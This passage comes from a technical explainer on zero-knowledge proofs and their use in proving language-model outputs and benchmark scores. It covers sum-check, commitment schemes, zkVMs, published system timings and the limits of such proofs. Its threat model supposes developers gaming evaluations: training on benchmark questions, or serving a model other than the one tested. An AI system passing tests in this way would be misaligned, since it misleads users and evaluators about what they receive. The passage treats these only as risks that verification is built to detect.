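4. Run the sum-check protocol on the weighted gate equation, taking each challenge from the hash.
5. Send the value of every column at the final point, with a proof that each value matches its commitment.

The verifier, which never sees the table, recomputes the hashes, checks that each round adds up, puts the column values into the gate equation, and checks the openings.

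Steps like these make the proof short but don't hide the values the prover summed. The message 8a³ + 2a + 1 depends on those values, so it could reveal something about them. *zkComposer* notes that a prover can prevent this by adding a random polynomial to the one it is summing. Designers who don't need secrecy can leave out the random polynomial.

### Choosing a commitment scheme

Systems differ mostly in their commitment scheme. *MTU* (2025) finds two common operations at the core of these schemes, building Merkle trees and computing long sums on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve provides a kind of arithmetic that is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for ordinary computers to undo.

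| Scheme | Trusted setup | Size of an opening proof | A large quantum computer could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KZG (elliptic curves) | Yes | Very small | Yes |
| Bulletproofs (elliptic curves) | No | Small, but slow to verify | Yes |
| FRI and similar schemes (hashing) | No | Often hundreds of kilobytes | Not by any known method |

In a trusted setup, someone picks a secret number, publishes encoded versions of its powers and deletes the number. Anyone who kept it could open a commitment to any value and so prove false statements. Usually many people each contribute a share of the secret, and the setup is safe if at least one of them deletes their share. A reader of a proof that needed a trusted setup should find out who ran it. If the only participant was the company whose score the proof supports, the proof adds little to the company's own claim.

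Hash-based schemes avoid this problem, but their proofs are larger, and longer proofs usually bring more security. The developers of Ethereum, a blockchain, face this trade-off because they want the computers on the network to check proofs instead of re-running every transaction. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked for proofs under 300 KiB and ruled out compressing them with a method that needs a trusted setup. It also set a target of 128 bits of security, which means forging a proof should take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

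The advertised security of many hash-based systems depended on unproven conjectures about how few spot checks are enough. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, writes that researchers have since disproved some of these conjectures, so a system advertised at 100 bits might offer only 80. Losing 20 bits cuts the computation needed to forge a proof by a factor of about a million. The Ethereum Foundation then gave proof developers until the end of May 2026 to reach 100 bits without conjectures, with proofs of at most 600 KiB, and until the end of that year to reach 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB.

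A third family uses lattices, geometric grids in which certain short vectors are hard to find. LayerZero, a blockchain company, uses a lattice-based scheme called Akita and is building a hash-based alternative. According to The Block's *LayerZero developing hash-based prover to add second post-quantum path* (2026), the company expects the hash-based version to be at least as fast and Akita to give smaller proofs. Both are meant to resist quantum computers. Ethereum plans to move its data commitments to hash-based ones for the same reason, and The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team* (2026) reports an internal deadline of 2029. The quantum threat is less urgent for someone reading a benchmark score, because a quantum computer built in 2035 could forge new proofs but would not cast doubt on a proof timestamped in 2026.

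### Matrix products at almost no extra cost

According to Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, the prover in any scheme spends most of its time committing to data and proving that the data are well formed. The circuit method requires the prover to commit to every intermediate value, and the schoolbook product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices has about two billion. Sum-check can prove a matrix product with much less work, because the product is already a collection of sums.

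The matrices from Freivalds' check, A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), can be written as the polynomials A(x, z) = 1 + 2x + z and B(z, y) = 5 + 2z + y. Setting x, y and z to 0 or 1 gives the matrix entries. The true product becomes C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy, which equals A(x, 0)B(0, y) + A(x, 1)B(1, y) for every x and y.

The verifier picks a random point, say x = 2 and y = 3, where the true C gives 100. If the prover had returned 23 instead of 22, its C would give 97 there. The prover must then use sum-check to show that A(2, z)B(z, 3), summed over z = 0 and z = 1, equals its C at that point. The product is (5 + z)(8 + 2z), which is 40 at z = 0 and 60 at z = 1, so the sum is 100 and a claim of 97 is false. The verifier picks a random z, say 4, and needs only A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16 to finish the check.

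For n × n matrices, the sum-check runs over only log₂ n variables. Thaler showed in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) that the prover can multiply the matrices by any method and then do only about n² extra work. In his experiment, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds, and the proof added 0.03 seconds, or 1.4%. The verifier took 0.67 seconds. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the proof added 0.13 seconds, or 0.7%.

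Freivalds' check adds no work for the prover, but the verifier needs the whole matrix C. The sum-check version ends with claims about A and B at random points. If B is itself the product of two other matrices, the prover can run the protocol again on the claim about B instead of sending the intermediate matrices. Thaler's example is an algorithm that finds the diameter of a graph with a million vertices by repeatedly multiplying matrices. Sending the intermediate matrices would take terabytes, while the whole sum-check proof takes kilobytes.

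### Lookup arguments

Many operations in a program are neither additions nor multiplications. Comparing two numbers, rounding, and replacing negative numbers with zero each take many gates. XOR, for example, compares two 8-bit numbers bit by bit and outputs 1 wherever they differ. A circuit has to split the inputs into 16 bits, check that each bit is 0 or 1, check that the bits recombine into the original numbers, and then combine each pair as a + b − 2ab.

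A lookup argument replaces these gates with a table. There are only 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, so a public table can hold the XOR of every pair, and the prover shows that its answer is the entry at the right place. Setty and Thaler's *Twist and Shout* does this with one-hot addresses. The prover represents the address as a list of 65,536 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at the chosen entry. The looked-up value is then the sum of address × table over all the entries, which sum-check can prove. The prover also has to show that the list contains only zeros and a single 1, because otherwise it could mix several entries.

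Committing to 65,536 numbers for each XOR takes little work in elliptic-curve schemes because all but one of the numbers are 0. Committing to a 0 takes no work, and committing to a 1 takes a single operation on the curve. The sum-check prover can also skip the zeros. For large tables, the prover can split the address into shorter lists that each contain a single 1 and together pick out one entry. Four lists of 16 numbers cover all 65,536 entries, so the prover commits to 64 numbers instead. Setty and Thaler estimate that their method takes the prover less than a tenth as much work as the best earlier techniques with similarly short proofs.

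Lookups also handle the wiring check that the circuit still needed. The outputs of all the gates go in a table, and the prover shows that it looked up each gate's inputs at the correct places.

### Circuits for one task and zkVMs

A developer can write a separate circuit for each task. This gives the fastest proofs, because the circuit contains only what the task needs and can use shortcuts such as the matrix protocol. But *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) notes that writing circuits by hand takes expertise and easily leads to mistakes.

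A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, replaces these with one general circuit that describes a simple processor. The developer writes an ordinary program, almost always in Rust, and compiles it to the processor's instructions. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how the system runs the program one instruction at a time and records the processor's registers, memory and internal signals in a table. Fixed equations specify what each kind of instruction must do to the next row, and the prover shows that all of them hold. RISC-V, an open instruction set, is the most common choice of processor.

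Jolt, a zkVM from the investment firm a16z, relies mainly on lookups. Setty and Thaler explain that it treats fetching an instruction as a lookup into the compiled program and executing it as a lookup into a table with 2⁶⁴ entries. That table is too large to store, but its structure lets the prover work with small pieces of it.

The virtual processor adds work to every step, since the prover has to account for fetching and decoding instructions as well as for the calculation. The processor may also lack features the program needs. *Proving the Wrong Program* finds that SP1 has the most open-source production projects of any zkVM, but SP1 does not support RISC-V's floating-point instructions, so programs must do fractional arithmetic with integer instructions. Despite the name, many zkVMs don't hide anything, so a developer who wants to keep model weights secret should check that the system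 offers zero knowledge.

### Recursion and folding

A verifier's check is itself a short computation, so a prover can write it as a circuit and prove that it ran correctly. This technique is called recursion. One of its two main uses is to split a long program into segments, prove them at the same time on different machines, and combine the proofs in pairs until one remains, so that the verifier checks only that last proof.

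Recursion can also shrink a proof. The prover first uses a fast system that produces a large proof, then uses a second system to produce a tiny proof that the large one is valid. *Prezta* (2026), which proves that a server applied its access rules correctly, cites a final proof of 256 bytes with a system called Groth16, though this adds proving time. Groth16 needs a trusted setup, so this step brings back the risk that hash-based commitments avoid.

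Checking a proof inside a circuit can take a lot of computation. Alpen Labs, a blockchain company, explains that for Bulletproofs the checking circuit could be larger than the circuit being proved. Folding schemes such as Nova avoid this by merging two claims into one before either is proved. Suppose the claims are 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover combines the left factors into 2 + 10 × 4 = 42 and the right factors into 3 + 10 × 5 = 53. Their product, 2,226, should equal 6 + 10 × 22 + 100 × 20. The 22 is the cross term, 2 × 5 + 4 × 3, which the prover had to commit to before learning the random number. If either original claim were false, the combined equation would hold for at most two values of the random number. A thousand steps can be folded together this way, with one full proof at the end.

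Recursion also weakens the theoretical guarantee. The inner verifier has to recompute the Fiat-Shamir hashes, so the outer circuit must contain the hash function. But the security proof for Fiat-Shamir treats the hash as a random function that no circuit could contain. Cryptography Engineering concludes that recursive proofs of this kind have no security proof, though this doesn't mean that anyone knows how to break them. Kadianakis also has a practical worry that each team combines its circuits in its own way. The Foundation wants each team to give a formal argument for the soundness of its recursion by the end of 2026.

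### What proofs cost in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Setty and Thaler estimated that a zkVM prover does hundreds of thousands of times as much work as running the program. At 100,000 times the work, proving a one-hour computation would take more than 11 years on the same machine. Splitting the work among many machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) measured the overhead on a real program, a small C compiler, by running it inside a zkVM called RISC Zero on a workstation with two graphics cards. Across 200 random programs, the median compile time was 78.91 seconds with a proof and 0.0092 seconds without one, a factor of about 8,600. This is lower than Setty and Thaler's figure, which compares total work rather than elapsed time. Elapsed time can make the overhead look smaller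 because graphics cards do much of the proving in parallel.

Ethereum has the best-documented large-scale costs. It adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so a proof has to be ready within that time to be useful. Kadianakis reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell by a factor of 45, and that by December 2025 zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware. The hardware needed also shrank. Succinct, the company behind SP1, estimated in its 2025 post *SP1 Hypercube* that proving over 90% of blocks in time would take about 160 RTX 4090 graphics cards, costing $300,000 to $400,000. It later reported in *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* that it had proved 99.7% of a sample of 954 blocks in under 12 seconds with 16 newer cards.

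Those are the developer's own measurements, but an Ethereum Foundation engineer's trial of a different zkVM, OpenVM, supports them. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports more than 36,000 proofs on Sepolia, a test network, also with 16 cards. Sepolia's blocks may be easier to prove than the main network's. ZKsync, the developer of the Airbender zkVM, claims that a single graphics card can prove an Ethereum block in 17 seconds without recursion and in under 35 seconds with it. On these figures, combining the pieces into one short proof takes about as long as proving them.

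Even small programs can be slow to prove. *Prezta* also used RISC Zero, and an empty program took 3.8 seconds because the system pads every execution to a power of two, in this case 32,768 processor cycles. Because of this padding, checking an access rule took either about 14 seconds or about 28. Much of that time went on verifying an RSA digital signature. Without this step, the time fell to 7 seconds for 88.6% of the rules, and *Prezta* proposes a purpose-built circuit for the signature verification.

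## Proving what a model computed

A provider can use these methods to prove that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The public inputs are the prompt, the reply and a commitment to the weights. The relation holds if running the model on the prompt produces that reply.

The model turns each token (a word fragment) into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes these lists through a stack of similar layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication with the weights. Attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, also applies softmax to turn a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Normalization rescales each list to keep its numbers in a similar range. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and uses those scores to pick the next token.

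The prover commits to the weights once and reuses the commitment. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) commits to the weights before any user sends a prompt, then commits to each run's intermediate values separately. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, takes about 39 minutes to commit to a 400-billion-parameter model, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

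### Real numbers as integers

Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part and are rounded after almost every step. A circuit works with integers, so the designer picks a scale and stores each number as a whole multiple of it. This is a fixed-point representation, and converting a model to it is a form of quantization.

With a scale of 0.01, the weights 0.37 and −1.25 become 37 and −125, and the inputs 2.04 and −0.60 become 204 and −60. The sum of the two products is 37 × 204 + (−125) × (−60) = 15,048. Multiplying two numbers also multiplies their scales, so this result is in units of 0.0001. To return to units of 0.01, the model divides by 100 and rounds 150.48 to 150. The integer model therefore continues with 1.50 instead of the exact answer, 1.5048.

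Division and rounding take many gates, so the prover supplies the answer and proves that it is correct. For example, 15,048 divided by 100 rounds to 150 if 15,048 is at least 14,950 and less than 15,050. Subtracting 14,950 from 15,048 gives 98, and a lookup shows that 98 is in a table of the whole numbers from 0 to 99. If the prover claimed 151, the difference would be −2, which is not in the table.

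Qu and colleagues used 16-bit integers in this way and measured the effect on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on one set of texts and by 0.3 and 0.4 on two others.

The integers must also stay small enough not to wrap around. zkGPT works in a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so this is rarely a concern. *Sable* uses a field of about 2³¹ elements because ordinary processors handle numbers of that size much faster. But a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, and some other steps come closer to the limit. *Sable* therefore includes bounds for every operation, so that any equation that holds in the field also holds for ordinary integers.

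### Matrix products, softmax and normalization

Sum-check proves the matrix products with little extra computation. Qu and colleagues reduced this work further by taking advantage of 16-bit numbers having only 65,536 possible values. Their prover calculates the multiples it needs in advance and replaces most multiplications with additions. On a single processor thread, this cut the time to prove all of GPT-2's matrix products from 9.8 seconds to 1.5.

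Softmax takes more steps. Suppose a token gives scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0 to three earlier tokens. zkGPT's method subtracts each score from the largest, giving 0, 1.0 and 2.0, and looks up e^(−d) in a table for each difference d. In units of 0.001, the entries are 1,000, 368 and 135, which sum to 1,503. Dividing each entry by the sum gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The prover supplies these shares and proves the rounding with range checks, as before.

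Normalization needs a square root, which the prover can supply as a rounded value and then check by squaring. For the square root of 150, rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies 12 and shows that 150 lies between the squares of 11.5 and 12.5. Qu and colleagues merged several steps into one such check, so the prover rounds once at the end instead of after each step, which also tends to make the result more accurate. Merging checks throughout the model cut the proving time from 33.2 to 21.8 seconds. Qu and colleagues also replaced GPT-2's activation function, which the model applies to each number separately, with a polynomial approximation that is easier to prove.

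In *zkLLMPoT*, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for four models with between one and two billion parameters, each reading 512 tokens. The products with the weights took only 4 to 6 seconds in total. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head has a score for every pair of tokens. With 12 heads and 512 tokens, each layer has over three million scores.

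### Joining the layers

A sum-check about the last layer ends with a claim about that layer's input at a random point. This input is the previous layer's output, so the prover runs another sum-check to prove the new claim, and continues layer by layer back to the embeddings of the prompt. *Sable* works in this order and keeps only one layer's data in memory at a time, which is necessary because a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion committed values.

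zkGPT proves all the layers at the same time. The run has already finished, so the prover can commit to every intermediate result first and check that each one follows from those before it. This makes better use of a processor with many cores and cut the proving time from 36.5 to 21.8 seconds.

Other systems prove each piece separately. *NanoZK* (2026) makes one proof per layer, and its proofs for the part of a layer outside attention are 2,016 bytes long, whether the embeddings have 64 numbers or 768. Attention is much harder to prove. One attention circuit for embeddings of 512 numbers needed more than 128 GB of memory. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a comparison of published figures, notes that NanoZK's time of about 68 seconds for a full layer at GPT-2's width is a projection, and that the largest full layer its developers measured had a width of 128.

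Separate proofs for each layer also let a verifier save time by checking only some layers. The conference abstract *NANOZK* proposes a statistical measure for choosing which layers to prove when proving all of them is impractical. A provider could then cheat in an unchecked layer. noze quotes the developers as saying that full soundness requires checking every layer.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses recursion to merge partial proofs into one short proof. Wang designed the method for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides proofs for individual operations, which developers can combine to cover different models.

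### Choosing the next token

Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for choosing a token, picks the one with the highest score, so the prover only has to show that no other token scored higher. Random sampling also needs a source of random numbers that the provider can't control.

*Sable* derives its random numbers from a seed that depends on a value the client sends. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the method lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so the second token covers 0.67 to 0.91. A random number of 0.80 selects the second token, and the circuit can check this with comparisons.

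Some systems omit all or part of this step. zkGPT takes the embeddings as a public input, so the conversion from text happens outside the proof. According to *Sable*, FlashProve does not check sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof still verifies as a proof of the shorter reply.

### One proof per token or one proof for the whole transcript

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A prover could generate a separate proof for each token's run, but this quickly becomes impractical. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that, at that rate, a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days.

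In practice, servers avoid repeating work by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens. A circuit could do the same, but Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepProve* that representing the stored memory in a circuit adds a lot of overhead. Their system proves that the finished sequence is correct instead of reproducing the steps that generated it.

A prover can prove a whole reply with one run of the model because of the causal mask, a rule in attention that stops each token from using later ones. When the model reads the finished transcript in one run, its scores at each position depend only on the text up to that position. In exact integer arithmetic, these are the same scores the model computed when it wrote the reply. The prover proves this one run and shows that, at every position in the reply, the next token is the one the scores select.

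*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea and takes its rounding scales from the weights alone. If the scales depended on the numbers in each run, a later token could change how the model rounded the numbers for earlier tokens, and the single run would no longer match the original.

On GPT-2 with a 512-token transcript, zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token to prove the computation, 767 times as fast as zkGPT. Most of the speedup comes from proving one run of the model instead of 512, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 to explain. zkGPT's own figures support this. Its 21.8-second proof covers a run over 32 tokens, which is 0.68 seconds per token if all 32 count, or about 1.7 times zkAgent's time.

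zkAgent also covers AI agents, which call external tools between runs of the model. It adds a proof that each tool result is genuine, either by proving the tool's program in a zkVM or by showing that the data came from a particular website over an encrypted connection. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and verifying it took 0.28.

### Speeds and who measured them

| System | Model | Coverage of one proof | Proving time | Verifying time |
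|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, Qu and colleagues | GPT-2, smallest version | One run over 32 tokens | 21.8 s in total, 16-core CPU | 0.35 s |
| DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Whole reply | 0.34 s and 0.70 s per token | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkAgent, Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | 512-token transcript | 0.40 s per token | 0.42 s |
| FlashProve, Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024-token request | 0.009 s per token, one H100 GPU | 17 s |
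| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096-token sequence | 0.023 s per token, one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 19 s |

The figures in the DeepProve row are converted from Gailly and colleagues' rates of 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3.

The first three rows don't show which system is fastest. The DeepProve and zkAgent abstracts give speeds without naming the processor or the version of the model, and GPT-2 and Gemma 3 both come in several sizes. Proving time also depends on the length of the text, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. *Sable* took 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384, the same total number of tokens.

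Qu and colleagues ran their own comparison with zkLLM, which proved GPT-2 in 15.8 seconds on an A100 graphics card. They attribute zkLLM's 30% lead to the card, which they estimate has 30 times the computing power of their 16-core processor. Their comparison is fairer than one based on published figures, though they were testing a competitor's system. zkLLM takes longer on larger models, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

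Every result in the table comes from the system's own developers. Qu and colleagues work at universities, as do Wang and colleagues. Six of DeepProve's ten authors list an affiliation with Lagrange Labs, which sells the technology, although a peer-reviewed security conference accepted the paper. The paper reports speeds 20 to 60 times those of earlier systems, while Lagrange's marketing claims proof generation "up to 1000x faster" than a baseline. Gailly and colleagues also report 1,855 tokens a minute when they spread the work over several machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't necessarily reduce the total computation.

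FlashProve and *Sable* also come from companies, Anthropic and MoonMath.ai, but both have published their code, so outsiders with a suitable graphics card can repeat the measurements. Attestable, a startup, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. noze points out that the company calls these alpha results and has not named its proof system, so outsiders can't assess its security. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Attestable has not published its code either.

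### Proving compared with running

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared six proof systems on small neural networks. noze calculates from its timings that one network took 75 times as long to prove as to run, although the paper itself cites a factor of around 1,000. ZKML, a 2024 system, took over an hour to prove a GPT-2 computation on Qu and colleagues' server. Polyhedra (2025), a company that sells proving software, reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core.

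Newer systems are much faster. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, the model that FlashProve uses. At FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. But that rate is for batches of 24 requests, so if each request has 1,000 tokens, everyone waits nearly four minutes for a proof.

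FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the comparison is with prompt processing. Writing a reply takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead would probably be lower for replies. *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own program for running the integer model, and its developers say proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. These ratios are thousands of times smaller than the zkVM overhead that Setty and Thaler estimated, mainly because both systems use circuits designed for language models.

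Proofs are about 19 MB for FlashProve and 135 MiB for *Sable*, compared with 101 KB for zkGPT. *Sable* also lacks zero knowledge, and its developers estimate that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. They recommend it for models with public weights.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Some current models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. One that uses 49 billion parameters per token does about 395 times as much work per token as the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. If proving time grows in proportion, zkAgent's 0.40 seconds per token would become 158 seconds, and a 1,000-token reply would take 44 hours to prove.

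This estimate rests on several assumptions:

- zkAgent's figure is for the smallest GPT-2, which zkGPT also used. If it were for the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, the estimate would fall to 13 seconds per token.
- The larger model reads a transcript of similar length, so that the cost of attention per token stays about the same.
- The same hardware can hold the larger model and its intermediate values, which the *NanoZK* result makes doubtful.
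- Proving time grows in proportion to the number of active parameters.

Measurements contradict the last assumption. *zkLLMPoT* found that a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long to prove, excluding the one-time commitment to the weights. One reason is that doubling the width of a layer quadruples its weights but only doubles the intermediate values that need rounding. If that trend continued to 49 billion parameters, zkAgent would take about 6 seconds per token. The number of parameters used per token can also be a poor guide to proving time. In *Sable*, proving a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token took 84.7 seconds, while proving a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights took 92.5 seconds.

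Scaling up from large models gives a much lower figure. FlashProve proves a model with about 16 billion active parameters at 0.009 seconds per token, and *Sable* proves its 32-billion-parameter model at 0.023. If proving time grows in proportion to parameter count, either would take about 0.03 seconds per token for 49 billion parameters. A 1,000-token reply would take about half a minute of GPU time, if the prover could handle the memory. So the 2.6-minute figure is a poor guide to how long proving a large model takes in late 2026.

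### The limits of a valid proof

A valid proof shows that the committed weights, run through the exact function in the relation, turn a given prompt into a given output, but not that the output is true. If GPT-2 writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an honest provider can still prove that the model produced that sentence.

The commitment must also belong to the right model. Anyone can recompute *Sable*'s commitment from published weights. If the weights are secret, a proof can still show that the model an evaluator tested is the one serving customers now, but someone has to vouch for what that model is.

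The proof covers an integer version of the model, but the provider may be serving the floating-point original, whose results can vary between machines. *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia texts. If disagreements were independent, only about 5% of 20-token passages would match throughout. Average quality suffers much less. For two related models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

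FlashProve has a similar mismatch. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's top choices, and none matched at every position. An honest provider that served the floating-point model could not prove those replies under the exact rule. FlashProve also offers a rule that tolerates some deviation, but it gives a dishonest provider more room to alter a reply.

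By default, a FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request covers only one generated token, although Anthropic found no measurable difference in speed when the proof covered every token of the reply.

If a provider serves the integer version, the proof and the reply refer to the same model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead tries to prove replies from unmodified floating-point software. Song reports no false rejections in tests on five models, but a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time, almost five times as long as *Sable* took for a model about 50 times larger. Part of the paper's zero-knowledge argument is also unproven.

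## Proving an evaluation score

A benchmark score is an average of the grades for many replies, so a developer that can prove what its model replied can also prove the score. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. The developer commits to the model's weights, usually by publishing a hash of them.
2. The developer or an auditor fixes the questions, the grading program and the rule for combining the grades.
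3. The developer runs the model on every question and proves that the committed weights produced each answer.
4. The developer proves that the grading program gave those answers the stated grades, and that the grades average to the stated score.
5. The developer publishes the score, the commitment and the proofs. Together they form an attestation that anyone can check.
6. Later, a customer picks a reply from the deployed model and asks the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

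A developer that publishes the answers and the answer key can skip the proof of grading, because readers can run the grading program themselves.

### The 2024 demonstration

South and colleagues tested the method on models ranging from a linear regression with 30 parameters to nanoGPT, a small language model with 250,000. Their software, ezkl, turns almost any model saved in the common ONNX file format into a circuit. They call their work the first end-to-end demonstration for arbitrary models, but credit earlier papers with suggesting proofs of accuracy and building narrower versions for image networks and logistic regression.

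The language model was by far the hardest to prove. One nanoGPT proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB proving key, a file of parameters that the prover must hold in memory. A reader could verify the proof in under three seconds, but it covered only one generated token. At that rate, one machine would take 32 days to prove a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, or 44 years if each answer ran to 500 tokens. The developer can prove the tokens in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

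Some developers won't want to publish their model's answers, because a rival could use them to train another model to imitate it. They can write another circuit that checks every proof and reveals only the score. For HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short programs, this circuit would also have to put the tokens in the right order, run each program and check its output. South and colleagues describe this approach as much harder than publishing the programs and letting readers run them.

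### Checking the deployed model

A proof of a score doesn't show that customers get the model that earned it. South and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. A vendor could tune a model for safety in a way that lowers its performance, publish the safety results, and then serve the untuned version.

One remedy is to let customers challenge replies after the fact. The provider answers immediately, saves the input and output, and proves the reply only if someone asks, which avoids the computation needed to prove every reply. Because the provider doesn't know which replies customers will challenge, it can't behave well only during audits. It fails a challenge if the committed weights would not have given that reply. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, 60 randomly chosen challenges would include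 at least one of them about 95% of the time. A late proof shows only that the committed weights can produce the reply, not that the provider used them at the time.

A developer could also measure its score with a long reasoning budget, then serve the same weights with a short one. Song therefore has the provider commit to the hidden prompt, the number formats and the sampling rule as well. Song's method proves only a random sample of the work behind each reply to save computation, so it tolerates some cheating. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in each category the method samples and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

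### Choosing the questions after committing to the weights

If a developer sees the 500 questions of a benchmark before it fixes the model's weights, it can train the model on the answers until the model gets every question right. A proof of the 100% score would still be valid.

In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor sends the test sequences only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't tune the weights to them. The trainer also has to turn the model and the scoring function into a circuit before it sees the sequences, so it can't change the scoring rule to suit them either.

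The default score is the loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text. *zkLLMPoT* cites published experiments in which extra training on biomedical text improved the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a rise in the typical probability of the next token from 27% to 37%. Such training also worsened the loss on the model's original type of text from 1.19 to 1.63, a fall in typical probability from 30% to 20%. An auditor who sent only biomedical sequences would have certified the improvement without detecting this decline.

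The protocol assumes that the auditor follows the rules. An auditor who leaked the sequences in advance, or picked easy ones as a favour, would make the score meaningless without invalidating the proof. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, mention that when a program generates the questions, the parties can reduce this risk by taking its random seed from a public source that nobody controls, such as a lottery result. If the lottery takes place after the trainer commits, neither side can know the questions beforehand.

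For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for a sequence of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters. Verification takes less than half a second. The researchers timed only the model's main operations, each separately on synthetic data, and added up the results, so these figures are not timings of a complete proof. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer does this only once per model.

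The "PoT" in *zkLLMPoT* misleadingly stands for "proof of training". In earlier work, the term meant a proof that someone obtained the committed weights by running a declared training procedure on committed data. *zkLLMPoT* leaves the training procedure and data out of the relation, so the proof would still verify if a trainer had copied a competitor's weights and committed to them. This omission also makes the method fast, because the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

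### The cost of 1,000 questions

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and each question with its answer comes to 500 tokens. The developer then has to prove 500,000 tokens. Dividing by published proving speeds gives these times:

| System | Tokens per minute | Time for 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 174 | 48 hours |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | 86 | 97 hours |
| DeepProve, spread over several machines | 1,855 | 4.5 hours |
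| *Sable*, Qwen2.5-32B, one graphics card | about 3,900 | 2.1 hours |

The DeepProve rates come from Gailly and colleagues. The rate for *Sable* comes from its run on four sequences of 4,096 tokens, and 500-token sequences may be faster or slower. At its developers' price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, the whole benchmark would cost about $8. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive and recommended secure hardware instead. By November, this was no longer true for a short benchmark.

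Proving is still slow for long tasks. An AI agent working on a software problem can read and write a million tokens. A thousand such tasks would total a billion tokens, which *Sable* would take about six months to prove on one card, even if it did not slow down on longer sequences. The developer would also have to prove the results of the agent's tools, as zkAgent does.

### Proving only some of the answers

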